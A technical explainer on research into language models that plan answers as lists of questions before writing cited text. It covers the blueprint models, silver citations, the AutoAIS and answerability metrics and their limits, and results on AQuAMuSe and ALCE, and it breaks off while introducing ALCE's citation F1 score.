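# Shashi Narayan and colleagues on planning text with citations

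## Why should a language model plan an answer before citing sources?

A language model is a program that writes text by predicting one word, or piece of a word, after another. Search engines and chatbots use them to answer questions directly, and many attach citations so that readers can check the answers. In *Learning to Plan and Generate Text with Citations*, Fierro, Amplayo and colleagues (2024) tried to make those citations more accurate. Their models first write a list of questions as a plan, then write an answer that follows the plan and cites its sources.

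The paper appeared at the 2024 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics. It has seven authors. Constanza Fierro, of the University of Copenhagen, and Reinald Kim Amplayo contributed equally as first authors, and Fierro did the work during an internship at Google. Amplayo was at Google DeepMind, as were the other five: Fantine Huot, Nicola De Cao, Joshua Maynez, Shashi Narayan and Mirella Lapata. The 2024 models and results are the group's work, not Narayan's alone, though the idea of planning with questions goes back to earlier work with Narayan as first author. Google Research's staff profile, *Shashi Narayan*, lists a senior research scientist in London who works on natural language generation and previously worked with Lapata at Edinburgh.

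In long-form question answering, a model answers a question in several sentences that combine information from several sources. One query in the paper is "What is so special about the pulmonary arteries and veins?" A retrieval system first finds passages that may help, ten per query in the main experiments. Any single passage may not contain the whole answer, so the model has to select, merge and order information from them to write its answer, which the paper calls a summary. After a sentence, the model can add an in-line citation, which is the number of the passage that supposedly supports that sentence.

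### True, faithful, attributed

Suppose a user asks about a town's lighthouse, and the retrieval system returns two passages. Passage 1 contains the year the lighthouse was built, 1871, and passage 2 contains the year the last keeper left, 1985. The model writes "The last keeper left in 1985" and cites passage 1. This sentence is faithful because the input passages together support it, but it lacks attribution because the cited passage contains nothing about keepers.

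If the model adds that the tower is 30 metres tall, the sentence may be true, but it is unfaithful because neither passage gives the height, and citing them would not make it faithful. If passage 2 gives the wrong year, then "The last keeper left in 1985", with a citation to passage 2, is faithful and attributed but false.

The sentence about the height is a hallucination. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2020), by Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, defines a hallucination as any part of a summary that the source document doesn't support, even if it is true. (Maynez and Narayan were joint first authors.) Annotators marked such passages in one-sentence summaries of 500 BBC articles and found them in more than 70% of the summaries. Some were correct, as when one model supplied "2016" as the year of a London mayoral election that the article left undated. But information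 brought in from outside the article was wrong more than 90% of the time, so unsupported statements by the systems of 2020 were usually false.

*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) counts a sentence s as attributable to a source P if a reader would affirm "According to P, s". The source need not contain the sentence word for word. In their example, an encyclopaedia paragraph gives George Harrison's date of birth (February 1943) and the release date of his first solo album (November 1968). It supports the sentence that Harrison was 25 when the album came out, although the reader has to work out his age from the two dates. Rashkin and colleagues deliberately left truth out of the test and treated the trustworthiness of the source as a separate evaluation.

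Applying the test by hand to thousands of sentences is slow, so researchers often use a classifier trained to detect entailment, which means that if one text is true, another must be too. To score faithfulness, they give the classifier a sentence from the answer and the whole input. To score attribution, they give it the sentence and only the passages that the sentence cites. The keeper sentence with its citation to passage 1 passes on faithfulness but fails on attribution.

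### Where citations come from and how often they fail

A system can write its citations together with the answer, or it can write the answer first and look for sources afterwards. Schreieder, Schopf and Färber (2025), in *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation*, surveyed 134 papers on generating text with evidence. Among the approaches that draw on outside sources, 58% retrieve the sources before writing and 18% search for them afterwards. Most of the rest use documents the user supplies, and a few let the model decide to search while it is writing the answer. In-line citations are the most common format, used in 62% of the studies.

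Fierro and colleagues' models retrieve passages first and write the citations as part of the answer, so a cited passage can at least influence the sentence that cites it. A search done after the answer is written can at best find a page that happens to agree with a sentence it didn't influence.

Neither arrangement guarantees a correct citation, and in deployed products the failure rate is high. In September 2026 Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, sent about 3,600 health questions to Google and collected the AI Overviews, the generated answers that Google places above its search results. They could check 12,175 cited statements. A classifier found support on a cited page for 47.1% of them. The classifier was somewhat too strict. Human coders disagreed with it on 19 of 100 sampled statements, and in 16 of those cases they saw support where it had found none.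 After correcting for these errors, Agnoli and colleagues estimated that 56.7% of the statements had support, with a 95% confidence interval from 45.3 to 68.6. In one failure, a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child bumped their head, and the Overview included an instruction to keep the child awake that appeared on none of the cited pages.

Earlier in the year, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) studied the same product in *Measuring Google AI Overviews* and found a much lower figure, with 11.0% of 98,020 claims lacking consistent support. The two figures are only loosely comparable, because their queries were trending searches, mostly about sport and entertainment, and a different model judged the claims. Part of the gap may also come from the test, which compared each claim with all the pages an Overview cited, taken together. A claim that cited the wrong page would therefore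 pass if another cited page supported it, which makes the test closer to a measure of faithfulness than of attribution.

In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) examined conversations donated by users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek, along with the search results behind each answer. They found that some claims rested on results the model had retrieved but never cited. Anyone trying to fix the system benefits from telling citation errors apart from hallucinations, because correcting a hallucination means changing the sentence, while correcting a misplaced citation only means changing the citation number. The annotation scheme in *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026), on errors in AI research agents, makes this distinction, with one label for hallucinations and separate labels for missing and insufficient citations.

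### From lists of names to lists of questions

Researchers in this line of work first used planning to reduce hallucination, before they applied it to citations. When a model answers directly, it selects what to cover as it writes, and nobody can inspect that choice. If it writes a plan first, the plan influences every later word, and a person or a program can edit the plan before the model writes the answer.

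In *Planning with Learned Entity Prompts for Abstractive Summarization*, Narayan, Zhao and colleagues (2021) used a simple plan called an entity chain, which lists in order the names, dates and numbers that the summary will mention. For a news item about a football transfer, the model wrote a chain with two clubs, the player "Liam Leahy" and the number two, and then a sentence containing all of them. Planning did not prevent the model from hallucinating the name "Liam". Narayan and colleagues state that the planning objective does not by itself ensure faithfulness, because a model trained on summaries with unsupported names learns to plan unsupported names.

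The chain did let Narayan and colleagues delete every entity absent from the article and have the model rewrite the summary from the shortened chain. On the harder part of their test set, where even the human-written summaries contained names or figures not found in the article, the share of entities with a match in the article rose from 0.357 to 0.746. Human ratings of faithfulness rose less, from 3.31 to 3.53 on a five-point scale.

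An entity chain lists the entities mentioned in a text but not the claims made about them. In *Conditional Generation with a Question-Answering Blueprint* (2022, published in a journal in 2023), Narayan, Maynez and colleagues replaced the entities with question-answer pairs and called the plan a blueprint. They took the idea from "Questions under Discussion", a linguistic theory in which each assertion in a text answers a question that usually stays implicit. The blueprint makes these questions explicit. For a short text on the Shelby Mustang, a sports car, one question is "Who built the Shelby Mustang from 1969 to 1970?" and its answer is "Ford".

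No dataset came with such plans, so Narayan and colleagues generated them automatically from the reference answers, the human-written texts that a model learns to imitate. A question generator wrote a question for each noun phrase and name in the text, which produced 18 questions for the Mustang text. A filter then discarded any question whose answer, when found again from the text, differed from the original phrase or name. Next, they split the text into small propositions and kept the question whose answer came last in each one, since new information tends to come late in a sentence. A second filter removed overlapping questions. They sorted the remaining question-answer pairs, four for the Mustang text, by where the answers appeared in the text.

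They trained three kinds of model on these plans:

- The end-to-end model writes the whole blueprint and then the whole answer in one sequence. The sequence gets long: on AQuAMuSe, a dataset of Google queries, web documents and Wikipedia answers, the blueprint raised the average training target from 114 words to 273.
- The multi-task model saves space by planning with the short answers alone. It learns to continue that plan either with the full text or with the matching questions, so the questions never guide the text.
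- The iterative model plans and writes one sentence at a time, looking back at the sentences it has already written. It never runs out of room, but it has no overall plan either.

The baseline was LongT5, a three-billion-parameter model for long inputs, trained on the same data to write the answer without a blueprint. One measure was ROUGE, which scores the overlap in wording between a generated answer and a reference answer. The variant used here finds the longest series of words that appear in both in the same order, with gaps allowed. ROUGE is a poor guide to faithfulness. In the 2020 study by Maynez and colleagues, a summary that said a nonexistent "UKIP leader Nigel Goldsmith" had become mayor of London scored 45.7 out of 100 for the single words it shared with the reference. Entailment scores agreed better with human judgments of faithfulness than ROUGE did.

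Narayan and colleagues therefore reported entailment as well. With D for the input and s₁ to sₙ for the sentences of an answer, the score is F = (1/n) Σ E(D, sᵢ), where E is 1 if the classifier puts the probability of entailment above one half and 0 otherwise. They also asked people to pick the best of three answers at a time, by how informative and fluent each was in comparison with the reference. The results on AQuAMuSe were:

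| Model | ROUGE | Entailment | Ranked best by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongT5, no plan | 61.43 | 82.52 | 49% |
| End-to-end | 58.96 | 83.64 | 39% |
| Multi-task | 59.24 | 83.37 | 39% |
| Iterative | 56.48 | 84.77 | 30% |

Planning made answers slightly more faithful but reduced their overlap with the reference. The iterative model scored 2.25 points higher than LongT5 on entailment and almost five points lower on ROUGE, and both differences were statistically significant. Human raters also ranked the planning models lower, although only the iterative model's deficit was significant, and the raters were not judging faithfulness.

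AQuAMuSe may also have been a poor dataset for showing a benefit, because its reference answers copy heavily from the web documents and a model that copies has few chances to hallucinate. On television transcripts, where the summaries use mostly new wording, the iterative model raised entailment from a very low 8.40 to 20.84.

None of these models cited anything, so the scores measure only faithfulness. The case for using question plans to improve citations was still theoretical at this point. Huot, Maynez and colleagues (2023) laid part of the groundwork with *Text-Blueprint*, a web demonstration that let users edit the plan. Users who add a question can hardly be expected to know its answer, so one version dropped the answers and planned with questions only. Fierro and colleagues also plan with questions only. The model either writes the questions itself or copies them from questions attached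 to the passages.

Narayan and colleagues argue that questions provide "a natural link between retrieved passages and their summaries". An entity is a weaker link. The year 1985 might appear in several passages about the lighthouse for unrelated reasons, so including it in a plan would not settle which one to cite. Passage 2 contains the answer to "When did the last keeper leave?", but passage 1 does not. The sentence "The last keeper left in 1985" answers the same question, so the question links that sentence to passage 2, the one it should cite.

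## How do the two models plan and cite?

Fierro and colleagues' abstractive model writes its own questions, while their extractive model copies them from the passages. Both models take in a query and a ranked list of passages, and write the answer, with in-line citations, directly after the plan.

### Plan and answer in one sequence

For the abstractive model, the formula is

p(B; S | q, {p₁, …, pₙ})

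Here q is the query, and p₁ to pₙ are the retrieved passages in order of rank, with n = 10 in the main experiments. B is the blueprint, a series of questions, and S is the answer, a series of sentences with their citations. The semicolon joins B and S into one sequence, and the vertical bar means "given". The p at the front stands for probability, not a passage. The whole expression is the probability that the model assigns to a blueprint and answer, given a query and its retrieved passages.

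A language model writes from left to right, so this probability splits into two factors. With P as shorthand for all the passages,

p(B; S | q, P) = p(B | q, P) × p(S | B, q, P)

The first factor is the probability of the plan given the query and the passages. The second is the probability of the answer, which is conditioned on the plan, B, because the plan's questions come before the answer. Training makes the target plan and the target answer jointly more probable.

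In 2023, Narayan and colleagues also tried using two separate models, one to plan and one to write. On AQuAMuSe, this version scored 61.40 on entailment, more than 22 points below the end-to-end model. They attributed the low score to the first model's poor plans, which led the second model to write poor answers.

Even in a single pass, the plan influences the answer but does not fully determine it. Asked to explain HTML, the language of web pages, the extractive model planned four questions but wrote three sentences. The answer to both of the first two questions was "HTML", and one sentence covered both. In an answer about tropical climates, the last planned question was about what some regions see in the wet season, but the last sentence was about when the driest month falls.

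### What changed from the 2023 plans

The new plans drop the short answers and have only one question per sentence, which makes them much shorter. Reference answers in AQuAMuSe average 3.65 sentences, and the 2023 procedure gave each one about eight question-answer pairs.

The questions are also coarser. Narayan and colleagues had earlier split sentences into propositions because a long sentence can contain several facts, and a single question usually covers only one. The advantage of the coarser questions is that each corresponds to one sentence, which is also the unit that a citation covers.

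Only the end-to-end model remains from the three 2023 variants. The multi-task model needs the short answers, which are no longer used. The iterative model would still have been possible, but the 2024 experiments do not show whether its lead on entailment would have carried over to citations.

The last change is the retrieval step, which picks out the passages most likely to help. The 2023 models were given web documents averaging almost 13,000 words per query, but could process at most 4,096 tokens (words or pieces of words), less than a third of that length. A citation can also usefully point to a short numbered passage.

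### Silver citations

AQuAMuSe has no citations and no record of which web document supports which sentence of an answer, so Fierro and colleagues added citations automatically for the models to learn from. An entailment classifier compares each sentence of a reference answer with the retrieved passages, and the sentence gets the number of the passage that supports it best. These are silver citations, as opposed to gold ones added by hand.

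The classifier is of a kind that did well in *TRUE* (2022), where Honovich and colleagues used 11 human-labelled datasets to compare 12 automatic checks of whether a text agrees with its source. Checks based on large entailment models were among the best, but every method had trouble with long inputs. That weakness should matter less here because the classifier compares only one sentence with one short passage at a time.

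The procedure also has weaknesses. If a sentence combines facts from two passages, a single silver citation covers only part of its support. Sentences that depend on the sentences around them are also a problem. In the reference answer about tropical climates, one of the four sentences begins "This latter fact is in direct contrast to" and has no citation, possibly because the fact it refers to can't be identified without the previous sentence. The model learns from the classifier's choices, including its mistakes.

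### A question for every sentence

The reference answers have no plans either, so Fierro and colleagues used each answer to generate the questions it addresses. They trained one question generator on SQuAD, a dataset of questions that crowdworkers wrote about paragraphs of text. They trained another on Natural Questions, which consists of real Google queries and is also the source of the queries in AQuAMuSe.

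Each generator can take a text alone and write a question that the text answers somewhere, or take a text and one of its sentences and write a question that the sentence answers. Neither generator needs a noun phrase or name to start from, unlike the 2023 one.

Fierro and colleagues illustrate the procedure with the query about pulmonary arteries and veins. The reference answer has three sentences. The first is about what the pulmonary veins do, the second about the four main veins and where they drain, and the third about the circulation they belong to. In the illustration, each generator writes three questions for each sentence and three more for the answer as a whole, which makes

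2 × (3 × 3 + 3) = 24

candidates. The experiments used ten questions instead of three, and the same answer would then yield 2 × (3 × 10 + 10) = 80.

The SQuAD question generator tends to produce specific questions, such as "How many pulmonary veins are in each lung?" The Natural Questions generator's questions read like search queries. It produces "where does the pulmonary vein carry blood to" for all three sentences and again for the whole answer, so the 24 candidates include several repeats.

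Word overlap then decides. For each sentence, the procedure looks at the questions written for that sentence and those written for the whole answer, twelve in the illustration, and keeps the one that shares the most words with the sentence:

- Sentence 1 gets a question from the whole-answer group. The closest matches there ask about the veins that "transfer oxygenated blood from the lungs to the heart".
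- Sentence 2 gets "Where do the four main pulmonary veins drain into?"
- Sentence 3 gets "What circulation are the pulmonary veins a part of?"

The three questions, joined in this order, form the blueprint. The abstractive model is trained to generate this blueprint followed by the three sentences with their silver citations.

Counting shared words is a crude way to choose a question, but it usefully favours questions that repeat most of a sentence and leave one piece out, rather than vague ones that would fit any sentence about the subject. The plan therefore already contains much of the answer. The question for sentence 2, for example, presupposes that there are four main veins.

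This also means that a plan made only of questions can contain errors. When the abstractive model plans an answer to a new query, it has no reference answer and could just as easily write a question about the *five* main veins. The answer would then probably repeat the mistake.

### Copying questions from the passages

The extractive model is meant to reduce that risk. Its formula is

p(B; S | q, {(p₁, Q₁), …, (pₙ, Qₙ)})

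The only new symbol is Q. Q₁ is the set of questions attached to passage p₁, Q₂ the set attached to p₂, and so on. Each set has five questions, so with ten passages the model has 50 to choose from.

The same two generators write these questions, this time from the passages. Each again produces ten questions per sentence and ten for the passage as a whole, so a passage of five sentences would yield 2 × (5 × 10 + 10) = 120 candidates. The procedure then picks five, one after another, choosing questions that share many words with the passage, but few with each other so that they don't all ask about the same fact.

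To make a training plan, the procedure matches these passage questions to the sentences of the reference answer. First, an answerability classifier removes the questions it judges to have no answer. The classifier reads a question and a text, and outputs "Yes" if the text answers the question and "No" if it doesn't.

Its training data came from SQuAD 2.0, which Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018) built for a closely related purpose in *Know What You Don't Know*. Systems of the time often gave a confident answer when the text contained none, so they had crowdworkers write over 50,000 unanswerable questions that looked answerable, and mixed them with the existing SQuAD questions. A strong system scored 86% on the old dataset but only 66% on the new one. If the unanswerable questions in a classifier's training data were all on unrelated subjects, it could rely on checking whether the question and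 text share a topic, which isn't enough on SQuAD 2.0.

For each sentence of the reference answer, the procedure then selects the remaining question with the highest word overlap, whichever passage it comes from. In the pulmonary veins example, which has five passages, the questions for sentences 1 and 3 come from passage 5, and the question for sentence 2 comes from passage 1.

The extractive model's questions may fit less well than the abstractive model's, since the generators wrote them without seeing the answer. A question can also come from a different passage than the one the sentence cites, because questions are chosen by word overlap and citations by entailment.

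A new query has no reference answer to match. The model was trained on examples in which every planned question also appears in the input, so it copies its questions from the input. In the HTML example, its first question is about "the standard markup language for creating web applications and pages", a phrase from the first passage, and the first sentence of its answer cites that passage.

Fierro and colleagues claim that copying has two advantages. First, the model is less likely to make things up. Suppose someone asks about the lighthouse and no passage gives its height. The abstractive model could still plan the question "How tall is the tower?", and would then have to make up a number or leave the question unanswered. The extractive model is unlikely to plan that question, because it copies questions attached to the passages. Second, each question has a known source, so a reader or a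 program can trace any part of the plan to a passage.

Neither advantage guarantees a correct answer. The generators can misread a passage. For example, the SQuAD-trained generator of 2023 treated 1970 as the last year Shelby American built the Shelby Mustang, but the correct year was 1968. A model that has copied a good question can still answer it wrongly or cite the wrong passage.

Before the extractive model can use a passage, question generators must write questions for it. For ten passages of five sentences each, they would write 1,200 candidates, of which 50 reach the model. A search company could do this once for each page in its index, but it would add work to every query on documents that a user has just uploaded. Fierro and colleagues assumed that no question generators would be available for new datasets, and tested only the abstractive model on them.

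### The language models involved

All five models belong to the T5 family, which Google released from 2019 on:

| Model | Training data | Task | Needed for a new query? |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongT5, 3 billion parameters | AQuAMuSe with plans and silver citations | Writes the plan and the answer | Yes |
| T5, 3 billion | SQuAD | Generates questions | Extractive model only |
| T5, 3 billion | Natural Questions | Generates questions | Extractive model only |
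| T5, 11 billion | SQuAD 2.0 | Judges answerability | No |
| T5, 11 billion | Adversarial NLI, a set of difficult entailment problems | Judges entailment | No |

The two classifiers are the largest models in the table, but they only help prepare the training data and score the results. After training, the abstractive model needs only the three-billion-parameter writer and a retrieval system.

T5 models have an encoder that processes the whole input and a decoder that uses the result to generate the output. In the original T5, the encoder compares every token with every other, so doubling the input length roughly quadruples the computation. In *LongT5* (2021), Guo and colleagues made long inputs practical with an encoder that skips most of these comparisons. They kept the ordinary decoder because their tasks needed only short outputs. The design suits this task because the input is long, with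 ten passages and fifty questions, while the output is only a short plan and a few sentences.

It also predates current practice, since most language models today are decoder-only, with a single module that reads the input and writes the output. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Encoder-Decoder or Decoder-Only?*, attribute the shift mostly to the success of OpenAI's GPT models rather than to any failure of the older design. They trained both kinds at sizes up to eight billion parameters. The decoder-only models used computing power more efficiently in initial training. After further training to follow instructions, the encoder-decoder models did as well or better on various tasks and ran more efficiently.

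A few new encoder-decoder models still appear. *T5Gemma 2* (2025) presents three small ones, converted from decoder-only models, and reports that they handle inputs of up to 128,000 tokens after pretraining on inputs of only up to 16,000.

Neither formula depends on the model's design. A decoder-only model can also write its questions first and then an answer with citations, and a large one may need only an instruction to do so, without training on silver citations.

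## Does planning make the citations more accurate?

Fierro and colleagues used six versions of LongT5 to test whether planning makes citations more accurate. Two write the answer directly, two write an abstractive plan first, and two copy an extractive plan first. One model in each pair cites its passages and the other doesn't. All six were trained on 6,599 examples from AQuAMuSe and tested on another 849. Each example has a query, ten passages and a reference answer of about 107 words on average. Planning raised the automatic citation score by less than two points. Human raters found an improvement of about 11 points, but only with extractive plans.

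### Where AQuAMuSe's passages come from

Kulkarni, Chammas and colleagues (2020), in *AQUAMUSE*, set out to simulate a search engine that combines several web pages into one answer. They began with Google queries that human annotators had already matched to a paragraph of Wikipedia, and kept those that had no short answer, such as a name or a "yes". The Wikipedia paragraph became the reference answer. (Their first release had 5,519 examples. Fierro and colleagues used a larger set of 8,162, including 714 for development.)

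To find sources, Kulkarni and colleagues compared each sentence of the paragraph with the sentences on 355 million web pages. They used a model that scores how close two sentences are in meaning, with scores near 1 for sentences that are almost the same. They kept matches that scored between 0.8 and 0.99, setting the upper limit to exclude copies of the Wikipedia page, and took up to seven of the best-matching pages for each query.

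The pages were chosen for their resemblance to the reference answer, which a real search engine doesn't have, so they often contain the answer in nearly finished form. For the query "what is a dream and why do we dream", the reference answer and one of the sources both begin by calling a dream a succession of images, ideas, emotions and sensations. Narayan and colleagues found that only 2% of the words and 31% of the four-word sequences in the reference answers were missing from the sources.

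This makes citing easier than it would be on the open web, because several passages often contain the same fact. In the example about tropical climates, all three citing models wrote almost the same sentence about monthly temperatures above 18 °C. Two cited passage 3 and the extractive model cited passage 1. Both passages give that temperature.

The matching was also imperfect. Kulkarni and colleagues accepted an example if three quarters of the answer's sentences had a match, and human raters confirmed only about 85% of a sample of matches. Kulkarni and colleagues report that the full web pages still contained enough information to reconstruct the answers. But Fierro and colleagues' models read only ten passages, so some reference sentences may have no support in those passages.

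### What AutoAIS and answerability measure

AutoAIS is the main automatic score for citations. "AIS" stands for "Attributable to Identified Sources", the name that Rashkin and colleagues gave their "According to P, s" test, and an entailment classifier takes the place of the human reader. Other researchers had introduced AutoAIS for short answers. Fierro and colleagues extended it to longer ones by scoring each cited sentence separately:

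AutoAIS = (1/|K|) Σ E(Cᵢ, sᵢ), summed over the sentences in K

K is the set of sentences with at least one citation, and |K| is their number. Cᵢ is all the passages that sentence sᵢ cites, taken together. E is 1 or 0, as in the faithfulness formula, which covers every sentence and uses the whole input instead of Cᵢ.

Suppose an answer about the lighthouse gives the year the last keeper left and correctly cites passage 2. It also gives the year of construction but cites passage 2 for it, when that year is in passage 1. AutoAIS is then 50%. Adding an invented height without a citation leaves the score at 50%, because uncited sentences don't count. Removing the wrong citation raises it to 100%, though the year of construction then has no citation for the reader to check. A model can therefore improve its AutoAIS by citing less. This may not have mattered much here, since every sentence in the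 paper's sample outputs has a citation, but AutoAIS alone can't rule out that citing less raised the scores.

Answerability is a score for the plan, equal to the share of planned questions that the cited passages answer, according to the answerability classifier. The questions have no citations of their own, so each is assigned the citations of its corresponding sentence. A model that doesn't plan has no questions, so it gets no answerability score.

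### The automatic and human scores

Fierro and colleagues also had people read the answers to 50 test queries and judge whether the cited passages fully supported each sentence. The raters agreed with one another 69.87% of the time. The last column of the table gives the share of sentences they judged fully supported:

| Citing model | ROUGE-L | Faithfulness | Answerability | AutoAIS | Fully supported (human) |
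|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unplanned | 63.72 | 86.73 | – | 72.64 | 46.91 |
| Abstractive | 63.49 | 88.05 | 92.27 | 74.16 | 49.41 |
| Extractive | 72.98 | 88.01 | 97.97 | 74.35 | 58.28 |

In their abstract, Fierro and colleagues write that planning "consistently improves attribution quality". Both planned models did beat the unplanned one on AutoAIS and with the human raters, but the size of the improvement varied.

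If the models' answers are about as long as the reference answers, each model wrote around 3,100 sentences on the test set. The abstractive model's 1.5-point lead over the unplanned model on AutoAIS is then about 47 sentences, and the extractive model's 1.7-point lead is about 53. If we treat the sentences as independent, the standard error of the difference between two models is roughly 1.1 points, so both leads could be due to chance.

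The human study is much smaller, with perhaps 180 sentences per model. The abstractive model's lead of 2.5 points amounts to only four or five sentences, too few to distinguish it from the unplanned model. The extractive model's lead is about 20 sentences, which is harder to attribute to chance. It is the paper's best evidence that planned models cite more accurately, though it barely shows up in the AutoAIS scores.

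A planned model can raise its AutoAIS score by writing more sentences that the passages support, or by citing the right passage more often. By the automatic scores, planning produced slightly better-supported sentences but hardly changed how well the models matched them to passages. Faithfulness, which doesn't depend on the citations, rose by 1.3 points with either kind of plan, nearly as much as AutoAIS did. The difference between the two scores roughly indicates how many sentences have support somewhere in the input but cite the wrong passage. It was 14.1 points for the unplanned model, 13.9 for the abstractive one and 13.7 for the extractive one.

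### One classifier for training and testing

All three AutoAIS scores are higher than the human ones, by 26 points for the unplanned model, 25 for the abstractive and 16 for the extractive. Part of the difference may come from the raters' stricter standard. They don't count a sentence as fully supported if the cited passage supports only part of it, but the classifier can still judge that sentence to be entailed.

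Another likely cause is that the same classifier produced the silver citations in the training data and scored the models' citations. The models learned its mistakes along with its correct choices, and it then marked those mistakes as correct. A model that reproduced the silver citations exactly, including the errors, would get an excellent AutoAIS score.

Narayan and colleagues had compared a classifier built in the same way with human ratings of faithfulness on a separate collection of summaries. The rank correlation was 0.774, where 1 would mean that the classifier and the raters ranked the summaries identically. That is a good result, but it doesn't apply directly here because those summaries came from systems that hadn't been trained on the classifier's labels.

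The shared classifier probably inflated the scores of all three models, since all of them trained on silver citations. It is less clear whether the classifier favoured the models that plan. It can't explain the extractive model's lead in the human study, because people made those judgments. But the probable inflation makes 74% unreliable as an estimate of the actual share of correct citations. In the human study, even the best model left about four in ten sentences without full support.

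### Plan or extra input?

The abstractive and unplanned models receive the same input, so any difference between them comes from training with a plan. The extractive model also receives the fifty passage questions, which may help it even if it never writes a plan. These questions are generated from the passages and identify facts that a reader might ask about, so the model can use them to decide what to include.

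Fierro and colleagues did not train an unplanned model with the passage questions in its input, so we can't tell how much of the extractive model's advantage comes from planning and how much from the extra input. Its 11-point lead in the human study reflects the two combined. In the cleaner comparison, the abstractive model gains 1.5 points over the unplanned model on AutoAIS and 2.5 points with human raters.

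The same problem affects ROUGE-L, where the extractive model is more than nine points ahead of the other two. Citing can't explain this, because the extractive model that doesn't cite also beats its abstractive counterpart, by 72.25 to 64.17. Planning in general can't explain it either, because the abstractive plan has almost no effect on ROUGE-L in the citing models. The higher score comes from something specific to the extractive set-up, which includes the passage questions.

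A leak from the reference answers would be a more worrying explanation, but the generators wrote the passage questions without seeing those answers.

Fierro and colleagues also conclude that learning to cite makes the planned models' answers more relevant (measured with ROUGE-L) and more faithful. ROUGE-L rose from 72.25 to 72.98 for the extractive model but fell from 64.17 to 63.49 for the abstractive model, so the scores only half support the claim about relevance. Faithfulness rose for both models, but by less than 0.2 points.

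### Do the planned models just copy more?

AQuAMuSe's reference answers take so much from their sources that a model can do well by copying. A sentence copied word for word from a passage is easy to support and cite. If planning merely encouraged the models to copy, the better scores would be little evidence of how well the models combine sources.

To check how much each model copied, Fierro and colleagues measured the share of word sequences in its answers that did not occur in the passages, for sequences of 3, 5, 10, 20, 40 and 80 words. The extractive model copied the least, with the largest share of new sequences, and the unplanned model copied the longest stretches. The extractive model also wrote the answers closest to the reference, and people judged its citations the most accurate.

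This rules out the simplest objection, but the extractive model still copies a lot. Most of its answer about tropical climates appears in nearly the same form in the other two models' answers. The same example shows that AutoAIS depends little on relevance. The reference answer is about tropical *savanna* climates, but all three models described tropical *monsoon* climates. This mistake lowers their ROUGE-L scores but would not lower their AutoAIS scores.

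### How closely the answers follow the plans

Each question in a plan was supposed to link a sentence to the passage it should cite, which works only if the sentence answers the question. Fierro and colleagues checked this sentence by sentence with the answerability classifier. In the models that cite, individual sentences answered 93.64% of the abstractive model's questions but only 79.97% of the extractive model's. The extractive model's full answers covered 91.22% of its questions, so many of the questions missed in the sentence-level check were answered elsewhere in the text.

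One query is about the difference between a regular file and a pipe file in Unix. The retrieved passages are a poor match, and several are about database backups. The extractive model copied the question "named pipes occupy how much space in the file system?" It then wrote that they occupy no space and cited the passage containing those words, as intended. Its other question was about the type of file that a backup to a pipe creates, but the corresponding sentence only distinguishes regular files from named pipes and doesn't answer the question.

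The model whose citations people rated best is therefore the one that follows its plan less closely. That is hard to explain if the citations improve because of the plan's questions, but it would make sense if much of the improvement came from having the passage questions in the input.

### Where to put the citation

Fierro and colleagues also tried tying the citations more tightly to the plan. Besides the usual in-line format, they tested three others:

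- In the question-and-passage format, each sentence cites both a planned question and a passage.
- In the plan-only format, the passage number comes after each question, and the answer has no citations.
- With implicit citations, the extractive model writes no citations at all. A program assigns each sentence the passage from which the model copied the corresponding question.

| Plan | Citation format | Answerability | AutoAIS |
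|---|---|---|---|
| Abstractive | In-line | 92.27 | 74.16 |
| Abstractive | Question and passage | 92.95 | 60.86 |
| Abstractive | Plan only | 93.67 | 61.49 |
| Extractive | In-line | 97.97 | 74.35 |
| Extractive | Implicit | 98.20 | 63.79 |

Answerability rose slightly in every case, but AutoAIS fell by 10 to 14 points. In the plan-only format, the model has to choose a passage before writing the sentence, which may explain the drop. The drop is harder to explain in the question-and-passage format, where the passage number still comes after the sentence.

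Implicit citations fail the AutoAIS test more often than the citations that the model writes itself (36% compared with 26%). This weakens Fierro and colleagues' claim that with extractive plans "attribution comes for free" because each question has a known source. Even when the source is known, the sentence may fail to answer the question, or may answer it with a fact from another passage.

Some of the gap may come from the shared classifier, because the in-line model learned from that classifier's choices, whereas implicit citations depend on the question generators. But this can't explain all of the gap, because the two other formats also use silver citations and score even lower.

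### Deleting questions from the plan

The largest gain on AutoAIS came from editing the plans. Fierro and colleagues took the abstractive model's plans, deleted the questions that the input passages couldn't answer, and had the model rewrite its answers from the shortened plans. AutoAIS rose from 74.16 to 81.25 and faithfulness from 88.05 to 89.45, while ROUGE-L fell from 63.49 to 63.12.

Since the model and the passages stayed the same, this is good evidence that changing the plan changes the citations. It also uses the list of intended content that only a planning model produces, which a program can check before the model writes the answer. However, the large answerability classifier would have to run on every new query to do this check.

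The size of the gain is harder to explain. Answerability, measured using only the cited passages, rose just from 92.27 to 93.08. If the remaining questions kept their citations, that rise would mean that fewer than one question in a hundred had been deleted, far too few to add seven points to AutoAIS. The model probably also changed other sentences and citations when it rewrote its answers.

The score of 81.25 also isn't directly comparable with the unplanned model's 72.64, because nobody cleaned up that model's answers. Deleting sentences that the passages don't support, for example, would have raised its score too. The human scores are for unfiltered plans, so they can't confirm the gain either.

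## Does it work on other questions and with other language models?

The queries in the AQuAMuSe test set resemble the ones that the models trained on. To see whether accurate citing carries over to less familiar questions, Fierro and colleagues ran one of their models on ALCE, a benchmark for answers with citations that Tianyu Gao and colleagues published in 2023. They gave the model no further training. ALCE has up to 1,000 questions from each of three datasets:

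- ASQA has ambiguous factual questions. "Who is the original artist of Sound of Silence?" could refer to a 1964 song by Simon & Garfunkel, an album of theirs or a 2016 song by Dami Im, and a good answer covers all three.
- ELI5 has how, why and what questions from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five", which call for a detailed explanation.
- QAMPARI has questions whose answer is a list of names, 13 on average.

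ASQA is the closest to the training data, because its questions originally come from Natural Questions, like AQuAMuSe's queries.

Fierro and colleagues ran only the abstractive model. The extractive model, the only one with a clear lead in the human study on AQuAMuSe, remains untested on other datasets.

### How ALCE scores an answer

Correctness measures how much of the expected content an answer contains. On ASQA, it is the share of the expected short answers that appear in the text. On QAMPARI, it is the share of the listed names that appear, and any five are enough for full marks. On ELI5, a language model first breaks the reference answer into separate claims, and a classifier then estimates how many of them the new answer entails.

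Citation F1 combines two scores for the citations:

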